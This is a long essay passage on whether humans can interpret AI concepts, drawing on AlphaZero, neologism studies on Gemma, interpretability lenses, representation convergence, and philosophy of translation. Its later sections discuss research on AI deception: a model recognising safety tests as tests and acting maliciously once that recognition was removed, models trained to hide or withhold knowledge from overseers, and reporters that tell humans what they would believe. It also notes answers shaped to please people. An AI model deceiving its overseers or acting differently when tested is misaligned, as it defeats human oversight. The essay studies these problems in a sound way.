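Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, the program McGrath had probed. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023, and the journal version followed in 2025. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful, contains nothing irrelevant, and can be passed from one agent to another.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The search records the line of play it rated highest and lines it rated lower. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which two strong versions of the program, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, chose different moves. The difference comes from something the program learned late in its training.

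For each position, they looked for a direction *v* on which the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ, for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. If the program's plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. This pushes most entries to zero and leaves out information irrelevant to the plan.

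Schut and colleagues focused on two late layers of AlphaZero's network. In both, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's own games spanned more independent directions than its representations of positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). The positions themselves were no more varied, so the researchers took the gap as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games do not.

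This produced a great many candidates, some of which applied to only one position or were already familiar. Schut and colleagues put them through two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They found other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, which they call prototypes of the concept. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help this student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
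2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if the first attempt came closer. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. A concept counts as "novel" here if it is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games when AlphaZero's own network processes both. A human player may still have had the idea.

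### How four grandmasters did

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. The players first tried to solve the puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried to solve new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. No one named or explained the concepts to them, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

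| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing examples | Solved after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

All four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so this mix of rises and falls would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so some improvement is likely.

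It is less clear what the players learned. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and the last set may have been easier than the first. Schut and colleagues point out that the players may just have learned to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

One puzzle illustrates what they were teaching. A grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can advance and attack it, and only then retreats to e3. The detour weakens the black king's shelter by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced.

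In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster who tried it could explain afterwards, in ordinary chess language, which enemy move the queen prevented and which pawn it protected. So we can translate each plan. Schut and colleagues roughly describe what the plans have in common, but they admit that their explanations may not capture it fully and that the exact common element is not obvious. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept's examples and two of four afterwards.

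Similarly, the interpreter on Pluto learned to use "drenn" without finding a definition. The chess study is therefore good evidence for claim 1 and some evidence for claim 2. It does not establish claim 2, because the players learned from examples only as a result of the method providing no written description, and nobody showed that a long enough description would fail. The study counts against claim 3 for the eight concepts on which scores rose.

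### A filter for teachable concepts

The study could not have supported claim 3, even if AlphaZero had a concept that no human could learn. If the earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn the concept either, the first filter would have removed it along with thousands of worthless candidates. If the earlier version could learn it, the concept might have reached the grandmasters, and their scores would not have improved. But with four puzzles per concept, this would look the same as bad luck or a harder second set. Scores stayed the same or fell on five concepts, and the results cannot show whether one of these is a concept that people cannot learn.

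The student in the first filter was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same architecture and the same kind of experience as its teacher, so it resembled a Plutonian child more than a human visitor. The filter therefore shows that one network can pass a concept to another, but it gives little evidence about whether a person could acquire it.

To look for an unlearnable concept, researchers would have to select concepts that a student network learns easily but human experts repeatedly fail to learn. This would take far more players and puzzles, and far more time, comparable to the thirty years that human visitors might spend on "drenn". Schut and colleagues could give the grandmasters only limited puzzles and time, and they suspect that more would have produced deeper insights.

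### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, of Google DeepMind, think that people will need a new vocabulary to understand AI systems. They assume that humans and machines sort the world differently, and conclude that understanding a machine is a problem of communication. Human communities solve this problem by coining words. Chess players talk about forks and pins to avoid describing each pattern every time, and the Dutch have "gezelligheid" for a sociable cosiness that English speakers need several words to describe.

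Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model, a program that predicts text and can answer questions. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They put the new word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjust only its embedding until the model gives the kind of answer they want.

They tried this on Gemma, a small model from Google, with three new words:

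- **Length.** When they asked for an answer of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000, Gemma never complied in their test. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word, it complied far more often.
- **Variety.** They asked Gemma to find a number between 1 and 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was still only about 20% after a hundred tries. With the new word its guesses varied much more.
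- **Quality by Gemma's own standard.** They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between its favourites and the answers it rated lowest. Asked for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it declined to provide unsafe recipes. Its average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

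The words for length and variety teach human concepts to a machine, so they cannot show that the machine has concepts we lack. The word for quality does convey a machine's concept to us, but we can say in English roughly what it picks out. Gemma gives high marks to enthusiastic, richly worded answers and low marks to refusals. This supports only claim 1. Despite their title, Hewitt and colleagues do not really claim more, since they allow that any concept may be describable in ordinary language, though the description might be long and cumbersome.

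Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well such descriptions work. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, and asked Gemma what each word meant. A larger model condensed Gemma's replies about each word into one long description. The researchers then replaced the new word in the request with either this description or a one-word synonym that Gemma had suggested. The table shows what percentage of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version reproduced. A figure above 100% means its answers went further than the examples.

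| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So a paragraph of English usually works almost as well as the trained word, though a single existing word does not. We would expect this if claim 1 were true, and it is evidence against claim 2 for these concepts. The result for "like" was poor because Gemma failed to describe its own habit, which can be described in five words of English. But the researchers chose all seven concepts themselves, so it is not surprising that people could describe them.

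Another of their new words comes closer to a concept that belongs to the machine. It stands for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a given alternative. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the researchers showed it a few examples, and 67% of the time when they used the trained word. This word is the reverse of "drenn" in that we can define it but not apply it, since few people could look at two answers and tell to which one Gemini would assign the higher probability.

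### When English words stop meaning what we expect

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, its list included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a version of Gemini from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity in both models but wouldn't mean that to an English speaker.

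This raises a problem for the researchers' test, which scores a description by how a model responds to it. A description could pass even though it would mislead any person who read it. We can think of a model's English as a dialect so close to ours that the differences are easy to miss. Still, the word "lack" supports only claim 1, because the researchers worked out what it did by trying it, much as Quine's linguist tries out "Gavagai?" on native speakers.

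A similar drift may affect the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. People read this reasoning to check what a model is doing. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. DeepSeek used further training to make a successor more readable. Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that are not normal English. These cases also fall under claim 1, because most of the surrounding text remains readable and helps a reader guess how the odd words are being used. If the drift went much further, a reader might have to learn the model's usage from scratch, and claim 2 would become relevant.

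### Which internal states can a model put into words?

A model's written reasoning can leave out some of its internal states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model could report, whether or not it does. They studied models from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

The Jacobian lens starts from the activations at some layer of a model. For each token in the model's vocabulary (a word or part of a word), it estimates how much a small change in the activations would raise the chance that the model produces that token, either immediately or later on. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to separate states that generally make a word more likely from states that happened to lead to that word on one occasion. The result is a ranked list of words for any point in the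 model's processing.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply". It output only the count, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, along with words like "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

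Only a few of these word-like states are strongly active at one time, and Gurnee and colleagues call the region they occupy the J-space. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space in Claude, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, these states may be so useful because once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can go on to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

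People may easily be able to describe a state outside the J-space, even though the model cannot report it. Similarly, a physicist can explain how a cyclist keeps her balance even if the cyclist can't. Researchers have found and named features for parts of speech and line lengths, which a model would rarely need to talk about. So the size of the region outside the J-space is not evidence for claim 2 or claim 3.

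The lens is also unsuited to finding a concept that people lack, for the same reason as the teachability filter. It describes every state in words already in the model's vocabulary, and so far it identifies only concepts that a single token can name. A concept without a name would appear as an odd mixture of words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to single tokens and regard the lens as approximate and incomplete.

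A familiar word on the list doesn't guarantee a familiar concept either, as "lack" shows. But some independent evidence comes from certain safety tests, in which the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model had recognised the test as a test. When the researchers removed those states, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before, as we would expect if the words meant roughly what they mean in English. The study therefore counts against claims 3 and 4 for the part of the model that seems to do most of its deliberate reasoning.

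### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a reason to expect that machine concepts will not be very foreign to people. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of the world that produces the data. This resembles the one-world, one-science argument, with networks in place of civilisations, but researchers can test it by comparing the networks.

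Two networks may have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. Instead they run the same items through both and compare how each network arranges them. Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 pictures, and for each picture we list its ten nearest neighbours in each network. If the two lists have four pictures in common on average, the overlap is 40%. For unrelated networks it would be about 1%. This comparison is local because it uses only the items that lie closest together. A global comparison, such as centred kernel alignment, uses the similarities between all the items, including those that lie far apart.

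*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) tests how much of the apparent convergence was due to chance. Large networks can score higher on some measures even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare many pairs of layers and combine the scores, which can raise the result further. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, matching each picture in one network with a random picture in the other, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

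According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), global similarity no longer grew much with network size after the correction, but local agreement still did. Larger networks agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this an Aristotelian view, in contrast to the Platonic one.

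Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best score among many layers can itself make the global trend disappear, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as "already overwhelming", and includes comparisons with the human brain, but finds no consensus about what they converge to. Researchers disagree much more about global structure than about neighbours.

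An interpreter depends on agreement about neighbours. If networks and people group things in broadly similar ways, researchers will usually have a starting point for interpretation, which makes claims 3 and 4 implausible for such networks as a whole. But this agreement allows many particular mismatches, so it has little bearing on claims 1 and 2.

The evidence is also narrower than the name of the hypothesis suggests. Networks of this kind learn mostly from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, so their agreement is little evidence of what minds with a different kind of experience would share with us. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that convergence, even if it is real, would not show that the networks are approaching one underlying reality. Most of these comparisons are between networks, and several networks could share a concept that no person has.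 The word "lack" is a small example, since two models used it in the same way and no English speaker uses it that way. Both models came from Google, however, so similar training may explain the shared usage.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow. They grant that it may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human ability, but they think it will widen again as machines surpass us. AlphaZero is consistent with both claims, since it arrived at many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, and its later training also produced ideas that surprised world champions. But Schut and colleagues searched only positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed, so they would have found late concepts whether or not the gap was widening. To measure the trend, someone would have to apply the same search to every stage of training and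 see whether the share of unfamiliar concepts rises.

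## What do the three arguments imply for understanding AI concepts?

The experiments on AI systems could hardly have revealed a concept that people cannot learn. We might use the arguments of Rescher, Davidson and Wittgenstein to predict what the experiments cannot show. But all three philosophers had in mind living creatures with bodies and surroundings, and each argument applies to an AI system only as far as the system resembles such a creature.

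### Different inputs and different goals

Rescher's argument predicts that systems with different inputs and goals will form different concepts. AlphaZero fits that description better than a language model does, because a language model inherits many of our concepts from its human training text. For the same reason, chatbots are weak evidence about aliens, although Djorgovski (2026), in *Imagining the Alien*, hopes that AI will give us new insights into advanced extraterrestrials.

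Networks that learn from unfamiliar senses are closer to Rescher's porpoises and jellyfish. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) gives the example of an electronic nose, which records how a set of gas sensors responds to a substance over time. A network trained on these recordings may rely on distinctions for which people have no natural category. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses but that no human concept adequately matches.

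Even then, an engineer knows what the sensors measure and can collect the substances the network groups together. Rescher's premise gives us reason to expect that we will lack words for some of the network's concepts and may have to learn some of them from examples, but no reason to expect a concept that nobody could learn.

### Interpreting a chatbot from scratch

If Davidson is right, we can attribute beliefs to a system only by finding it mostly right, so we must be able to interpret most of the beliefs of any system we can treat as having them. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) extends this to statistical models and argues that charity and triangulation are necessary for any system to have determinate beliefs. But a statistician usually decides what the quantities in her model stand for. Nobody decided this for the states inside a neural network, so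 an interpreter has to work it out.

Suppose she starts with a chatbot's words, as Davidson's interpreter would. She cannot assume that its English is our English. Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that when a program prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a further and controversial argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. So she follows the same four steps that she would on Pluto.

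The interpreter begins by recording which sentences the chatbot holds true and what is going on around it. Kurt, Davidson's German speaker, accepted "Es regnet" when it was raining near him, but a chatbot has no weather around it to respond to. If the chatbot takes only text, she has to describe the rain, or tell it a story about a key in a chest and ask where the key is. She is then matching its sentences with other sentences rather than with events, and she has already assumed that it understands the story. She does better with a chatbot that accepts photographs, since she can show it a wet street.

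An interpreter also has to find out what a language model holds true. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that on many issues a model gives no stable verdict, or gives one that depends on the wording of the prompt. He compares this to people who half believe something. The interpreter can ask each question many times in different words and keep only the answers that stay the same.

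The principle of charity is then very easy to apply. If an interpreter takes the chatbot's words in their ordinary English sense, most of its consistent answers to everyday questions come out true, and she is unlikely to find another translation that makes nearly as many of them true. She can test whether it uses "river" to mean river or watercourse by asking it about thousands of cases in an afternoon.

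When she works out what each word contributes to the sentences that contain it, she finds that a few words have odd uses, such as "lack" as a request for brevity, and gives each a second entry in her dictionary.

False answers give an interpreter the most trouble. She has to consider more than a false belief or an unusual meaning, because a chatbot's sentence might express no belief at all. Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that when he denies that language models literally have beliefs, he means only that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for what they say, even where it would be appropriate if a human said the same thing. The chatbot might also have the correct information and say something else, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Davidson could mostly ignore this possibility, since people who rarely said what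 they believed could hardly teach their children to talk. Training a chatbot does not depend on its sincerity in this way.

### What changes when the interpreter can look inside

Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis restated the problem with an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis admitted that nobody is ever in this position. Chalmers observes that AI researchers nearly are, because they know a network's structure and activations and can test what it would do under other conditions.

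David Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers aim for a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and might be treating either as a goal, a fact or a supposition.

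According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives a mental state its content appeal to the information the state carries or to how the system uses it. Researchers can test for both. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and trained probes to read the position from its activations. A probe could detect whether a black tile was on e4, so the activations carried that information. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile on e4, the network chose moves that suited a board with a white tile there, so it was also using the information.

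This goes beyond what Davidson's interpreter could do, because the network only makes moves and produces no sentences about e4. Davidson would deny that it has beliefs about the board, since he thought that belief requires language. Chalmers avoids this dispute by widening the notion of attitude. In his wide sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. An interpreter can therefore attribute states to a system that never puts them into words, as long as she does not insist on calling them beliefs.

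She still needs something like charity. To train the probe, she needs boards correctly labeled by whether e4 has a black tile. In effect, she assumes that the network is right about the cases she can check. In Othello she can check every case, but she could not train a probe this way for a question that no person can answer.

Chalmers also describes a way of reading structured thoughts from activations. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Using all three, they could read off that Greg lives in Italy. Davidson's interpreter has a similar task when she works out how words combine into sentences.

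Altering a network can also show that an interpretation was too generous. Meng and colleagues (2022) found the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited it to make the model answer "Rome". The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would accept both sentences, so it is doubtful that the edit gave the model this belief. It may have changed only something closer to a verbal habit.

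Lewis records each of Karl's beliefs by filling in a blank with a sentence in our language or in Karl's. Chalmers thinks a log may also need propositions that neither language can express, and that we might have to invent notation to capture them, if only imperfectly.

### Contents that none of our sentences express

Cappelen and Dever have considered what we could do with such propositions. Their *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) argues that theories of meaning focus too much on human beings, and tries to generalise them to cover AI systems. In a later paper, they consider whether an AI system might have contents that are not ours.

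In one thought experiment, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. Its examples of this factor include a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. Perhaps no word or phrase of ours describes what these examples have in common.

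A follower of Quine or Davidson might object that radical interpretation always produces some translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently, yet find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. They add that the method might never get started, because it works only if the system has beliefs and desires, which the system may lack.

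The case of the mysterious factor supports only their reply about categories. The factor resembles the Plutonian word "drenn", since we know that it is a category and can study examples of it. So translation fails in part, which Davidson's later view allows. Davidson could accept their other reply too. He would say that a system without beliefs is not speaking, and that its outputs have meaning only through the people who use them, as a thermometer's reading does. The disagreement is about whether such a system could have contents of its own. Eklund separates the question of whether AI systems genuinely understand language from his own question, which is how the meanings in their languages would relate to ours if they do.

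Cappelen and Dever accept that we need some reason to say that a thing has contents. Their example is someone who points to the positions of the quartz crystals in a pet rock and claims that the rock is saying that it's snowing. They suggest asking what contents do for us, such as helping to explain actions and judge whether they are reasonable, and then checking whether a system's states do anything similar for it, which the rock's crystals do not.

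If a system passes this test and we still cannot translate it, Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to proceed. One is to build a bridge by finding a content of ours that corresponds to the system's without being the same. "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", but a listener who took every "ouch" to mean "I am in pain" would follow most conversations. The other is to adopt the system's concept ourselves. We might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash. We want "gloobish" to mean what the system's own state means. If it means only "whatever makes the red light flash", we have learned nothing, because we could also introduce a word for whatever a line of Greek means without being able to read the line. We often borrow words from human experts who know more than we do, but Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether deferring to a machine would work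 the same way.

### The diamond in the vault

An interpreter can also fail when the machine has no alien concepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault will show under each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the video correctly when a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want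 to train another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train the reporter is to choose cases simple enough for people to know what happened and adjust the reporter until it answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two quite different reporters that this training might produce.

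- The **direct translator** works out from the predictor's states where things actually are, and puts the result in human terms, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and the plan, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

Four invented cases show how the two compare when someone asks whether the diamond is there.

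| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks off with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and clumsily tapes a photograph of it over the lens | A photograph with visible tape | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and flawlessly fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes | No, because people would label it wrongly |

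If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters agree on all of them, so training does not favour the direct translator. If some labels are wrong, training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and make three mistakes. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, including the mistakes, while the direct translator matches only 997.

The principle of charity does not help here, because an interpreter who applied it without restraint would get the human simulator, which makes the predictor agree with us even where we are wrong. Charity works on Pluto because the interpreter and the Plutonians can see the same rivers, but it misleads when the system knows more than the interpreter. Davidson could rightly reply that charity allows for mistakes on either side, and that a good interpreter sometimes learns from the people she interprets. But she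 learns by finding that they were right in cases she can eventually check.

### Is this the indeterminacy of translation?

The two reporters resemble Quine's rival translation manuals because both fit all the available evidence but give incompatible answers in other cases. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's, which sounds like writing a translation manual.

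Quine's manuals would all fit everything that speakers are disposed to say in any circumstances, and he concluded that there was no fact about which one was right. The two reporters, by contrast, disagree when someone fakes the video well enough, and a guard who opened the vault could see which of them was right. They also differ internally, because the human simulator ignores everything in the predictor except the video and the plan. So there is a fact about which reporter we have, but people cannot label the cases that would reveal it.

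Something closer to Quine's problem could still arise, because the direct translator exists only if our concepts correspond to some function of the predictor's states. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over a year. The predictor might represent the position of every atom, while one translation counted the result as the same diamond and another as a fake. There might then be no fact about which translation was better. Christiano and colleagues avoid such cases by choosing straightforward questions, such as whether the camera shows what is really happening in the room.

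### What researchers have tried since

ARC held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, such as one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn the reward by varying its answers in ways unrelated to the diamond.

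Burns and colleagues (2022), cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), used no labelled answers to find directions in language models' activations that track truth. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, which is a small part of the coherence that Davidson expects of any believer. But a typical person's opinions are coherent in this way too, so a direction that tracked what people would say might also meet this condition. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, in the hope that the model will later answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

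*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) studied models that sometimes give false answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover the correct answers from these models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. Other groups have trained decoders to interpret a model's activations, like the reporter in the vault. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second personality within the same model to reveal what the first one knows.

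Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods for exposing the secret involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to withhold answers when the overseer seemed not to know the answers. Their strongest model resisted such methods much better than earlier models had.

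In this kind of experiment, the researchers know the right answers, which lets them score and compare their methods. But success does not show that a method would work when nobody knows where the diamond is. Finke and colleagues still call the problem a key one in AI safety.

### The lion reversed

The reporter in the vault example answers in plain English, but its answers may only reflect what we already think. On Schroeder's reading, we can also translate the words of Wittgenstein's lion, though the lion remains an enigma because of how it lives. A chatbot uses our words but does not share our way of life.

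If Wittgenstein is right that someone can master a language and still not understand its speakers, then a chatbot's fluent English does not guarantee that we understand it. His lion example carries over less well, because the lion puzzles us by what it does, and many chatbots do almost nothing except produce text.

The zoologist relied on the lion's behaviour to translate its word as "furious", but we have less behaviour to help us interpret a chatbot's words. Suppose a chatbot says, "Your recipe is making me hungry." We know what a person would mean by this, but the chatbot has no stomach and won't go looking for food. We have better reason to call a silent lion hungry when it stalks an antelope. If developers let chatbots act on their own, for example by buying things or running experiments, we will have more behaviour to compare with their words.

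*Expertise revisited I* (2016) offers a reason to expect that chatbots could share our form of life after all. It argues that the lion would be unintelligible because it had grown up among other lions, not because of its body. If people raised a lion cub that could converse, it could learn to talk about chairs as we do, although it could not sit on them comfortably. On this view, a person can share a group's form of life by being immersed in its language, without taking part in its activities.

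A language model has been immersed in our language, but it learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote for each other, while the cub learns by talking with people who answer and correct it. Developers usually then train chatbots on people's reactions to their answers, which is a little more like the cub's upbringing. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) sets a stricter condition, that applying psychological words to an artificial form of life would make sense only if it resembled human psychology and behaved like one of Wittgenstein's language users.

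It seems best to judge word by word whether an AI shares our concepts. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes Wittgenstein's argument that a word has meaning only if people can in principle check its use within a shared practice. We can check whether a chatbot calls the right things chairs, so there is little reason to doubt that it uses "chair" as we do. It is much harder to say what would count as a mistake when it says it is hungry.

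Cappelen and Dever also find the comparison mixed. They are fairly optimistic about understanding a talking lion, which seems to them a lot like us in the relevant ways. They think AI systems are in some respects less like us than lions are, since the systems plausibly have no appetites or fears and do not directly control a body. But people build these systems to tell ducks from geese and malignant tumours from benign ones, and in that respect the systems are more like us than our pets are.

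### Interpretable in principle or by present methods

Something might be interpretable in principle even if we have no method for interpreting it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) deals with what is possible in principle. It calls a machine's concept alien if the concept matters to the machine's computation but people cannot understand it, even with effort and good explanations. It proposes a principle of explanatory optimism, which in its strong form holds that people could understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, clear explanations and memory aids. The weak form holds that they could understand most of it. The paper offers no argument for either form and leaves open which intelligences are suitable, but it argues that interpretability research may be fundamentally flawed if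 even the weak form is false.

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a network's states can be divided into groups in more ways than anyone could describe. This does not refute the strong form because, as they acknowledge, most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in how the network works. For example, a tiny network of ten on/off switches has 1,024 possible states, which can be divided into two groups in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, or about 10³⁰⁸. If the states vary continuously, as they do in an idealised network, there are more divisions than finite descriptions, just as Rescher found more facts than sentences. Only experiments can show whether a trained model uses a division that we cannot express.

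They therefore suggest looking for states that researchers can find repeatedly and alter with reliable effects, but that the available methods describe only weakly or inconsistently. This is a sensible way to find candidates, although any feature that is hard to name may be so because of a flaw in the method.

None of the three arguments shows how good our methods for understanding AI concepts are. If Davidson is right, someone could interpret any system that has beliefs, but his interpreter has unlimited time on Pluto, while a company may have to decide within weeks whether to release a model. We understand the question about the diamond, but researchers still have no reliable way to get an honest answer to it. If Rescher is right, a machine may have concepts very different from ours, but his argument doesn't establish whether we would need an afternoon or thirty years to learn them. On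 Schroeder's reading, Wittgenstein's remark is about what we fail to understand after translating someone's words, so it doesn't explain how to translate them.

Researchers might also manage without an interpretation for some purposes. Pierucci and colleagues point out that someone can locate, measure and change a state without being able to say what it represents. Engineers could suppress a state that made a model behave badly, just as a doctor can use a drug without knowing how it works. But they would know only about the effects they had thought to test.
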